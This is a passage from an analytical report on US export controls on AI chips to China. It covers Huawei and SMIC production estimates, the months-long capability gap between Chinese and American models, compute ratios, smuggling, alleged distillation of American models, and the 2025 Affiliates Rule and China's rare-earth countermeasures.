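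Blablová and Rahman put SMIC's yield on advanced dies (the share that work) below 50 per cent, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC. But SMIC is adding capacity quickly enough to make up for much of this. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated that it could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. That would be enough for tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if SMIC didn't also have to make phone chips and other products.

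Memory is probably the tighter limit, since Huawei's stock of foreign memory was running down and China was not yet making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. CXMT is the most likely Chinese supplier, but HBM is much harder to make than ordinary memory because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer in an eight-layer stack has a 95 per cent chance of being good, only about 66 per cent of stacks will work.

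### Estimates for 2026

Forecasts of Huawei's output for 2026 differ by a factor of 20 or more, mainly because they measure different things.

| Basis | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| One forecast of Huawei's domestic Ascend production | 80,000 B300-equivalents | about 180,000 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the foreign memory Huawei had left | 280,000 910Cs | about 210,000 |
| Huawei's reported target for its new 950PR chip | 750,000 | about 315,000, or 750,000 if each chip matches an H100 |
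| All of SMIC's advanced capacity, with unlimited memory | more than 10 million dies | more than 3.8 million |

The last figure is what SMIC's factories could produce if memory were not a constraint. The two lowest are based on the assumption that memory will limit production, and Epoch AI's covers only chips that Huawei can finish with its old stock of memory.

The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* gives the 950PR figure as a target, so actual output may be lower. The chip's value in H100e is also uncertain. Press reports say it is about 2.8 times as fast as an H20, which would make it 0.42 H100e, but that comparison uses 4-bit calculations, which the H20 does not directly support. Tom's Hardware places the chip between the H100 and H200, which would more than double the total.

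Huawei could in principle make both the 280,000 910Cs and the 750,000 950PRs if it has a separate supply of memory for the new chip. At the 910C's January price of about $13,500, all of these chips would bring in nearly $14 billion. Huawei reportedly expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, so it may not expect to produce the full number of both.

American companies make far more AI computing power than Huawei. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it develops with Google, reached the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is more than six times the low end of Huawei's 950PR target for the whole year. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American one.

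### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

SMIC makes advanced chips without the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that TSMC uses, because China has never been able to buy one. It instead uses older machines, which print circuits with light of a much longer wavelength. To make a fine pattern, SMIC splits it into several coarser ones and prints them on top of each other. SMIC reached the 7-nanometre class this way in 2022, earlier than many experts thought possible. But each extra exposure takes time and has to line up almost perfectly with the others, which raises costs and lowers yields.

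Huawei is reportedly developing an EUV machine that, like ASML's, produces light by firing lasers at drops of tin. Barath Harithas, in his paper for CSIS, said Huawei had a prototype in testing and was aiming for volume manufacturing by 2027. According to press reports in December 2025, however, a prototype in Shenzhen could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip, and the government was aiming for chips in 2028.

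Less than 1 per cent of the light's energy in an EUV machine reaches the wafer, because every mirror on the way absorbs some. The machine therefore needs a very powerful light source and extremely smooth mirrors, all in a vacuum. It also has to position wafers to within a few nanometres at high speed and run for weeks without failing. ASML shipped its first demonstration machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV for mass production until about 2019. Chinese engineers know which design works and can study ASML's machines, so they will probably need less time, but volume production before 2030 would be surprisingly fast.

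A second Chinese project would use a particle accelerator to produce a continuous beam of EUV light. This could be more efficient, but several of the technologies it depends on still need major advances.

### When domestic supply could matter

Chinese chips already matter for running AI models for users. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to use Huawei's chips for this work and keep their Nvidia chips for training, so each Huawei chip can free an Nvidia chip to train models.

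How soon China's own chips could support frontier training depends mostly on CXMT. If it makes HBM in volume in 2027 or 2028, Chinese chip production could grow quickly, because SMIC should have dies to spare. Laboratories would then need one to two and a half years to install the chips and develop models on them, so the effect on Chinese models would appear between about 2028 and 2031. That is probably too late to prevent the US lead Anthropic hopes for in 2028, but early enough to shrink it soon afterwards. EUV would matter later still. Blablová and Rahman expected China to remain at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade, unless the controls eroded or China solved several problems in record time.

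### Whether the controls sped it up

Anthropic is right that Beijing was building its own chip industry before the controls. China's national AI plan of 2017 named hardware as a weakness, and large investment funds and subsidies followed. Beijing also kept limiting purchases of the H20 and H200 after Washington had allowed them, which suggests that it would have favoured Chinese chips even without the controls. But those limits may be a response to the controls. Washington had banned the H20 and allowed it again within three months, which gave Beijing good reason not to rely on the H200.

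The controls probably sped up the spread of Chinese chips. In 2022 Chinese companies had little reason to put up with Huawei's software, and Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market. By 2025 Chinese suppliers had 41 per cent. Subsidies alone would probably not have moved companies like ByteDance so quickly if they could still have bought the best American chips.

Controls on memory and chipmaking tools had the opposite effect. In December 2025 Moolenaar predicted that Huawei's next chip would be a step backwards because it would have to rely on Chinese factories. He was right if the 950PR's speed matches the lower estimate of 0.42 H100e, which is well below the 910C's 0.76. So far the tool and memory controls have probably held back Chinese supply more than the chip controls have encouraged it. That could change once CXMT and SMIC can meet the demand the chip controls created.

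### The four dates for licensed sales

Licensed sales were lawful, so nobody had to detect them. The dates show when each government allowed or stopped them.

| Chip | Rule began | Sales reached scale | Detected | Route closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | October 2023 rule left it just outside the limits | 2024 | Not applicable | April 2025 by Washington; reopened in July 2025, then discouraged by Beijing |
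| H200 | October 2023 rule covered it; case-by-case review from January 2026 | Not reached; perhaps 80,000 chips sold in the quarter to October 2026 | Not applicable | Beijing never approved large imports; Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped shipping |

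## The distance between American and Chinese models

In most independent tests in 2026, the best Chinese AI models were between four and eight months behind the best American ones. American companies held perhaps 7 to 16 times as much compute as Chinese companies, so China would be further behind if compute alone decided how good a model is. The gap may be smaller partly because Chinese laboratories distil American models.

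### Counting the months

Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and measures how long ago an American model first scored higher. Between 2023 and late 2025, this gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the 14-month-old GPT-4.

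In May 2026 Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. From January to late May, the best open model trailed by an average of four months. This measure is generous to open models because it counts one as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score higher, the average is six months. The average difference in score was 8 points. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

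Models also come out weeks or months apart, so a Chinese model rarely matches the score of an earlier American one exactly. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 (150.0) was then eight months old and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) was five months old, so the estimated lag depends on which one an analyst counts from. scaling01 recommends fitting smooth lines through both countries' scores instead, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* OpenAI's best model that month was 7.8 points ahead of Kimi K2.6, a lag of between six and seven months at a rate of 14 points a year.

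### Government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, found a somewhat larger gap. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 matched American models released only two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and two were not public, so developers could not easily have prepared for those two.

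CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. Abilities are put on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times higher. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 would succeed about 7 per cent of the time.

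The gap varied widely by test. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 was within about three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a set of abstract puzzles, the scores were 46 and 79.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. The gap between China and the United States may have narrowed by two months since April, but CAISI also left out the abstract puzzles on which DeepSeek V4 had done badly.

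The UK's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, only on hacking skills. Its paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts both 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open models the institute tested through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best American models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. The institute considers the simulation weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

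Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 did not take full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the leading American models did so in an average of 20. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model on cyber tasks by October was GLM-5.3, which scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

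| Source and date | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to late 2025 | Best Chinese and best American model, many tests | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and best closed model, many tests | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | about 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, four fields | about 6 |
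| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese models and the best closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open and best closed model, cyber only | 6 to 7 |

### Claims that China has caught up

Other comparisons suggest that the gap has almost disappeared. Stanford University's AI Index called it "effectively closed", with the top American model leading by 2.7 per cent in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). In October Bloomberg Intelligence put DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 3 per cent behind the best American model on the LiveBench test, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

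Percentages like these can't be converted into a lead in months. The two LiveBench scores were 81.1 and 83.4. If these are shares of questions answered correctly, DeepSeek's model made about 14 per cent more mistakes, and the questions that separate two strong models are usually the hard ones. Only three Chinese models were in LiveBench's top 15.

Public tests may also overstate the abilities of Chinese models. *How far behind are open models*, an essay by people who run their own AI test, found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. Scores can also be too low, because some testers use outside hosting companies, which may run a Chinese model badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running the Chinese models on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce their developers' results.

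### Open models and Chinese models

Epoch AI's May figure measures the gap between open and closed models, which is not strictly the gap between China and the United States. The figure would shrink if an American company released the best open model, even without any Chinese progress. It would grow if Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their best models, even if they kept improving as fast as before.

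The gap between American and Chinese models was similar to the gap between closed and open models in early 2026, because nearly all the leading Chinese models were open and the leading American ones were closed. Alibaba kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed, but it scored slightly lower than the open Kimi K2.6 on Epoch AI's index.

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners at first, and American laboratories often use a model internally before selling it. Chinese laboratories may hold models back too, but they have had more reason to publish quickly, because they rely on open releases to win users.

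### Whether the gap has grown

The gap has shown no steady trend since 2023. It fell from 14 months in May 2024, and later measurements mostly lie between four and eight months. CAISI's chart of the two countries' best models shows a fairly stable American lead of about eight months. The British cyber results suggest that the gap narrowed during 2026, while Epoch AI's average gap for open models rose from three months, in data ending in October 2025, to four. Both changes are small enough that the choice of models and tests could explain them.

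In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind American ones because of export controls, China's still-maturing chip systems and a crackdown on distillation. Even if this forecast is right, a nine-month gap would still be within the range seen since 2023.

The difference in ability can grow, however, even if the lag in months stays constant. Epoch AI found that models that reason step by step have advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not. A seven-month lag equals about 8 points at the faster rate and 3.5 at the slower one.

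Measurements of the gap have had little effect on the debate in Washington. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently shown China behind, but that commentators keep describing it as catching up. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

### The ratio of compute

According to *China's AI runs on American chips*, a November 2026 article by the careers and research organisation 80,000 Hours, Chinese models are six and a half months behind American ones, and the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China.

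Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a ratio lower than 16 to 1 for the end of 2025. If 660,000 H100e was about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, the world had about 22 million H100e. China held about 1.9 million, including smuggled chips. Even if American companies had owned all the rest, their advantage would have been no more than about 11 to 1. If the chips that Chinese companies rented abroad are included, using ChinaTalk's figures, it falls to about 7 to 1. The higher ratio may reflect American purchases during 2026 or a different way of counting.

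With fivefold annual growth in the largest training runs, instead of fourfold, and runs in proportion to each country's total compute, an advantage of *k* times is worth

12 × ln(*k*) ÷ ln(5) months.

This formula leaves out improvements in method. At Gregory Allen's estimate of a threefold gain in efficiency a year, effective compute grows by 5 × 3 = 15 times. If both countries learn the new methods at once, ln(15) replaces ln(5), and the same ratio is worth fewer months:

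| American advantage in compute | Months, from growth in compute alone | Months, if methods also improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 15 | 9 |
| 11 times | 18 | 11 |
| 16 times | 21 | 12 |

So a good part of the mismatch comes from the simpler formula. The measured gap of four to eight months is still somewhat smaller than the 9 to 12 in the last column. The correction weakens Anthropic's plan, because an elevenfold advantage would then give a lead near the bottom of the plan's range of 12 to 24 months. The lead would be larger if Chinese laboratories learned new methods late, or if the best methods worked only for companies with a lot of compute.

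### What smuggled chips are worth in months

The same formula gives a rough value for smuggling. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e to the 1.2 million that China had bought legally or made itself multiplies its compute by 1.55, and

12 × ln(1.55) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 3.3 months.

| Smuggled compute, H100e | Increase in China's compute | Months at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.24 times | 1.6 |
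| 660,000 | 1.55 times | 3.3 |
| 1.6 million | 2.33 times | 6.3 |

By this estimate, smuggling has shortened the American lead by about 3 months (about 1.5 to 6). If the lead is now 6 months, it might have been about 9 without the smuggled chips.

That is probably too high. If methods also improve threefold a year, the central figure falls to about two months. It also falls to about two months if China's starting point includes the roughly one million H100e that its companies rent abroad, because smuggled chips then increase the total by a smaller proportion.

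The calculation also assumes that a smuggled chip is as useful as a legal one and that every addition to the national total makes the largest training run bigger, which is not true of chips in small, scattered lots. But if one leading laboratory received most of the smuggled B200s, they could help China's best model much more than the national average suggests. Chips that arrived in late 2025 would hardly have affected the models that CAISI tested the following spring.

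### How much of the lead the controls explain

Estimating the effect of the controls requires guessing how much compute China would have had without them. Nvidia said in November 2023 that China and the other countries covered by the new rule had accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese companies had obtained that share of the world's 22 million H100e, they would have had between 4.4 and 5.5 million at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk puts the number they could actually use at 2.8 million, including rented chips.

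The difference amounts to about three to five months at fivefold growth, or two to three if methods improve as well. The controls may therefore account for about a third to a half of the present lead, and American companies' money and earlier start may account for much of the rest. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. They might not have been able to afford a fifth of the world's chips even without the controls, in which case the controls had a smaller effect. But the controls also left more chips for American companies to buy, which the calculation does not include.

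### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a laboratory sends it many questions, keeps the answers that pass some check, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Answers that show their reasoning step by step are especially useful. The stronger model's owner has already done the long trial and error that taught it to reason, so the copying laboratory needs far fewer chips to reproduce part of that ability.

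DeepSeek showed how well a model can learn from another model's answers in its January 2025 paper on R1. It trained a model with 32 billion parameters by trial and error, and that model solved 47 per cent of the problems in an American mathematics competition. It then trained a model of the same size on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, and that one solved 73 per cent. DeepSeek was free to copy its own model, but American companies forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing ones.

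In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had identified the laboratories from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. The same month, OpenAI told the House committee on China that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third parties to get around its access limits.

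The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further in November, concluding that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It added that American firms were helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models.

There are good reasons to doubt that distillation explains so much. The accusations come from competitors, and outsiders cannot check them without the account records. Some of the exchanges may have been ordinary use or testing. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than a fifth of the number of examples in DeepSeek's own experiment, although a small number of well-chosen answers can help a lot. The 13 million exchanges attributed to MiniMax are much harder to dismiss.

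Even with distillation, a laboratory still needs to start with a capable model of its own. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, more than DeepSeek used for V3. A laboratory without that much compute could train on an American model's answers and still end up with a poor model.

Copying an American model by training on its answers, known as distillation, would leave some traces in the measurements. A laboratory has to wait for the model's release and then collect answers and train on them, so it should stay a few months behind however many chips it has. It should also do worse on tasks where the American model refuses to answer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on hacking tasks. American companies block many requests for help with hacking, which would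 leave a copier with fewer examples. But a shortage of compute for practising long tasks could also explain the results.

### A small gap beside a large compute advantage

One explanation for the remaining mismatch is that the controls take effect with a delay. Smuggling and renting chips weakened the October 2023 rule just as it should have begun to affect Chinese models, and American laboratories have meanwhile moved to larger clusters of Blackwell chips. If Chinese laboratories cannot do the same, the gap should widen in 2027, though the measurements so far show little sign of this.

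The size of a training run may also matter less than the formula assumes. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as xAI's Grok 4, which came out six and a half months earlier and, by Epoch AI's estimate, took 86 times as many operations to train as Kimi K2.5. Compute is an unreliable guide to scores even among American models. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with an estimated 13 per cent of its training compute. Epoch AI calls its estimates for both American models speculative, but errors are unlikely to explain a factor of 86. Better methods, distillation and tuning to public tests could all have contributed.

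China's chip shortage may mainly limit how many people its companies can serve and how many experiments they can run. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that OpenAI devoted a great deal of compute to research on its next models, while his team used most of its compute to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, warned at the same event that the gap might be widening.

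Moonshot's search for European chips, reportedly mainly to serve users, fits this explanation. DeepSeek's prices fit it less well, because a company short of chips would normally charge more, and CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. DeepSeek's efficient design may explain its low prices, as may China's price war, in which companies accept very low margins to gain users.

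DeepSeek has also said that the shortage affects its models. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, it admitted that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models, and blamed this on training it with less compute. Liang Wenfeng had complained about the chip bans in 2024, when his laboratory was much less famous. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to excuse slow progress, but admitting to one does not help them win customers.

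### Telling the explanations apart

The rental rule of November 2026 provides a test of the delay explanation, provided most large rentals end on schedule. If the gap on private tests then widens between August 2027 and August 2028, that would be good evidence that compute still matters and that its effect comes late. If the gap stays at six months despite a growing American advantage in chips, that would suggest that Chinese laboratories can make up for the lost compute with better methods or by copying.

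Blocking distillation should have a faster effect, because a laboratory that relies on copied answers would lack them when training its next model. That effect will be hard to measure separately, because American companies have been tightening their defences at about the same time as the government restricts rentals. Models that outsiders cannot use offer a cleaner comparison. If Chinese laboratories take much longer than usual to match the abilities that Anthropic first reserved for its partners, they have probably been learning a lot from the models they can reach. UK AISI cautioned that its 4-to-7-month figure was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

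A shortage of chips for deployment and research would show up in how many tokens each country's companies process, how long their customers wait and how much compute their researchers get, but not in test scores alone. Companies rarely publish such figures, and one with too few chips has little reason to disclose how it rations compute among its researchers.

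## October 2025: a rule against evasion and China's rare-earth response

Closing loopholes may widen the American lead, but it also gives China a reason to retaliate. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to stop blacklisted companies from buying through their subsidiaries. Ten days later China announced export controls on rare earths, metals that factories around the world need for motors and electronics. The United States suspended its rule six weeks after it began, in exchange for China suspending its new controls.

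### The 50 per cent rule

Until then, the Entity List covered a listed company and its branches, but not its legally separate subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) warned that listed companies could set up new foreign firms to place orders for them. BIS then had to find each firm and publish a rule naming it, and by then the owner could have registered another.

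The new rule, usually called the Affiliates Rule, took effect on 29 September 2025. It automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by one or more listed companies. Stakes are added together, so the rule covers a company owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another, according to the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a second firm, which owns half of a third, the rule covers the third firm too, although the listed company's indirect share of it is only a quarter.

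The rule depended on ownership rather than control, so a firm could stay outside it even if a listed company owned 49 per cent of the firm and held most of its board seats. BIS told sellers to treat such ties as a warning sign. A seller who did not know who owned a customer had to find out or apply for a licence, and could be liable for a breach it did not know about.

The rule changed fairly little for advanced AI chips, because firms with Chinese parents had needed a licence for those since 2023. It mattered more for chipmaking tools and other goods that many Chinese companies can buy unless BIS has listed the buyer. It probably would not have stopped Huawei's alleged purchases through Sophgo or the alleged diversion through Company-1, since neither Sophgo nor Company-1 was known to be a subsidiary of a listed company.

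The rule covered Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes cheap chips for cars, because BIS had put its Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024. On 30 September the Dutch government took the power to block Nexperia's decisions, citing concerns about how its owner was running it. On 4 October China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, and by the end of the month Honda was cutting production in North America because it was short of chips.

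### From 9 October to the truce

China already required export licences for seven rare earths under *Announcement No.18 of 2025 of The Ministry of Commerce* (2025), which the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) issued on 4 April, two days after President Trump announced worldwide tariffs. On 9 October the ministry and the customs agency published six more notices. According to *中国出口管制新规要点解析*, by the Chinese lawyers 贾, 蒋 and colleagues (2025), these covered lithium batteries, graphite, superhard materials, further rare earths, and the equipment and technology for processing them.

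MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) had the longest reach of the notices. It required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to export certain goods, even from one foreign country to another, if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of the goods' value. The goods included magnets, parts containing them, and metals for coating chips. A German firm would need a licence to ship a $10,000 motor to Ohio if the motor's magnets contained $10 worth of Chinese dysprosium.

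MOFCOM said it would normally refuse exports to foreign military users, companies on its own control lists, and subsidiaries at least half owned by those companies. It would decide case by case on materials for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, materials for the tools that make them, and AI research with potential military uses. Nvidia's leading chips fall well within that range, so Beijing could in principle have delayed their production. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, a companion notice, No. 62, restricted rare-earth technology and technical support. This would have made it harder for other countries to build their own supply.

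On 10 October Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, along with export controls on critical software. Manufacturers faced a possible shortage of parts and a much higher tariff on those they could still import. The 0.1 per cent threshold was not due to apply until 1 December, and no factory ever had to comply with it.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. That day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview that the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule. The law firm ArentFox Schiff (2025) found it notable that the announcement did not come from BIS, which had written the rule. Washington also dropped the 100 per cent tariff, while Beijing agreed to pause its October controls and help restart Nexperia's shipments, according to TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details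 on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025). Lowenkron (2025) reported that China would also end its investigations of American chip companies.

MOFCOM suspended Notice 61 on 7 November, 24 days before the 0.1 per cent threshold was due to apply (ChemRadar, *Announcement of the Ministry of Commerce 2025 No. 61*, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November.

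The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) claimed more, saying China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths, but the licensing system of April 2025 stayed in place. A year later, rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*, a reposted news analysis.

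### Why rare earths worked as a threat

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals that are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from one another. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply and makes a similar share of the strongest permanent magnets. The metals are a tiny part of the cost of a car, so a carmaker would pay several times the usual price for them, but it may be unable to buy them at any price if Beijing withholds an export licence.

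Stocks are so small that some manufacturers evidently had less than two months' supply when the April 2025 controls began. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May because it was short of magnets, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift model on 26 May, about seven weeks after the controls.

New sources of rare earths take years to develop. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay for much of a large expansion by MP Materials, the main American rare-earth producer, whose new magnet factory was due to start up in 2028. Japan began looking for other suppliers after China held back shipments during a dispute in 2010, and took more than a decade to cut its dependence on China from roughly 90 per cent to 60.

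If a factory has *s* weeks of stock and loses a share *c* of its deliveries, its stock will last

*s* ÷ *c* weeks.

With eight weeks of stock and three-quarters of its deliveries gone, it would have to cut production after about 11 weeks. To keep going for three years, until a new magnet plant could open, it would need 117 weeks of stock. (These numbers are for illustration.)

Chip controls work much more slowly than rare-earth restrictions and can take more than two years to affect China's AI models. An American president who closes a loophole may therefore face idle car plants within months and see no benefit until near the end of his term. That makes a rare-earth threat effective even if the chip controls are worth more to the United States in the long run.

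The threat also has drawbacks for China. Each time Beijing uses it, foreign buyers have more reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. China depends on selling manufactured goods abroad, so the 100 per cent tariff was a serious threat in return. China's strength also varies by mineral. It produces 99 per cent of the world's low-purity gallium but mines only 36 per cent of the world's antimony, according to US government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

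### Whether the American rule caused the escalation

China published its notices ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, which suggests that the rule prompted them. Notice 61 also has a 50 per cent ownership clause of its own. 贾 and colleagues, drawing on the ministry's public answers to questions, read the notices partly as a targeted response to recent American restrictions. In Busan, the United States then agreed to suspend the rule in exchange for China suspending its notices, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes.

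But ten days is very little time to write six technical notices and get them approved. Notice 61 alone lists controlled metals, alloys and magnets in detail, sets out a licensing procedure and includes a template for exporters to fill in. Most Chinese government offices were also closed for a public holiday from 1 to 8 October. Officials could have worked through the holiday, but it seems more likely that they already had most of the text ready.

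China had been building towards such controls for years. Its export control law took effect in December 2020, and detailed rules on goods with military uses followed in December 2024. That month China also banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the ban was widely seen as retaliation for new American chip controls. 贾 and colleagues regard the October notices as a further step in building this system.

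Beijing had other reasons to act in October. The United States was about to charge port fees on Chinese ships, and a meeting between Trump and Xi was weeks away, so new controls would give Xi something to trade. The exchange in Busan doesn't establish why Beijing acted either, since governments often trade concessions on disputes that began separately.

China had most likely already prepared most of the controls before the Affiliates Rule, which then affected when China published them and perhaps how far they went. Officials could have added the 50 per cent clause at short notice. A firmer conclusion would require dated drafts, which China has not published.

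### When the suspensions ran out

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to extend the Busan deal by two months, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). Both then renewed their suspensions shortly before these were due to expire. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) contains the American renewal, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports the Chinese one.

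| Suspended measure | Suspension due to end | Extended to |
|---|---|---|
| American Affiliates Rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 | November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

A week after the first renewals, BIS restricted large rentals of chips to Chinese companies. MOFCOM replied on 17 November that China would "take countermeasures" if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Its response in June to the guidance on overseas subsidiaries was milder. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reports that it asked Washington to correct its mistakes. The foreign ministry called the November rule economic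 coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Five days later, China extended its pause on the minerals ban anyway. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, suggested that Chinese officials blamed the new rule on divisions within the administration and saw Trump as their best hope of preventing more rules. Bringing back the rare-earth controls would have destroyed the truce and probably turned him against them.

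Both governments have kept up the pressure in other ways. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and said it could double the rate if talks collapsed. On 30 November China imposed export controls on some advanced robots and their parts. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that Beijing cited national security, and does not describe the controls as a response to the chip rule. On 1 December MOFCOM again criticised the rental rule but announced no countermeasure.

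### The cost of closing a loophole late

The Affiliates Rule was in force for only 42 days, and it restricted some trade for even less time because BIS had issued a temporary licence for some subsidiaries. While the rule is suspended, BIS has to list subsidiaries individually, as it did when it added Megaspeed and six other companies in November 2026. The National Law Review warns exporters that the rule's return may depend as much on trade diplomacy as on compliance policy. Companies that expect another suspension have less reason to spend money checking who owns their customers.

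An earlier rule would probably have met less resistance. The Entity List dates from 1997, and the US Treasury had applied a 50 per cent test to its own sanctions for many years. If BIS had adopted the test when few large Chinese companies were on the list, it would have affected fewer subsidiaries and fewer of their suppliers abroad. Each later listing would have covered subsidiaries from the start, so the disruption would have been gradual. By 2025 many companies had built their business around the old standard, and BIS changed it for all of them at once. China also had a licensing system by then that let it retaliate quickly.

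Nobody can test this, because the United States did not act early. China withheld rare earths from Japan in 2010, before it had its later export control law, so it might have retaliated against an earlier rule too. The dispute over subsidiaries also overlapped with disputes over tariffs and port fees, so it is impossible to say how much of China's response a rule would have provoked on its own. And the United States kept its chip controls throughout, so the episode provides little evidence of what Beijing would do to get those removed.

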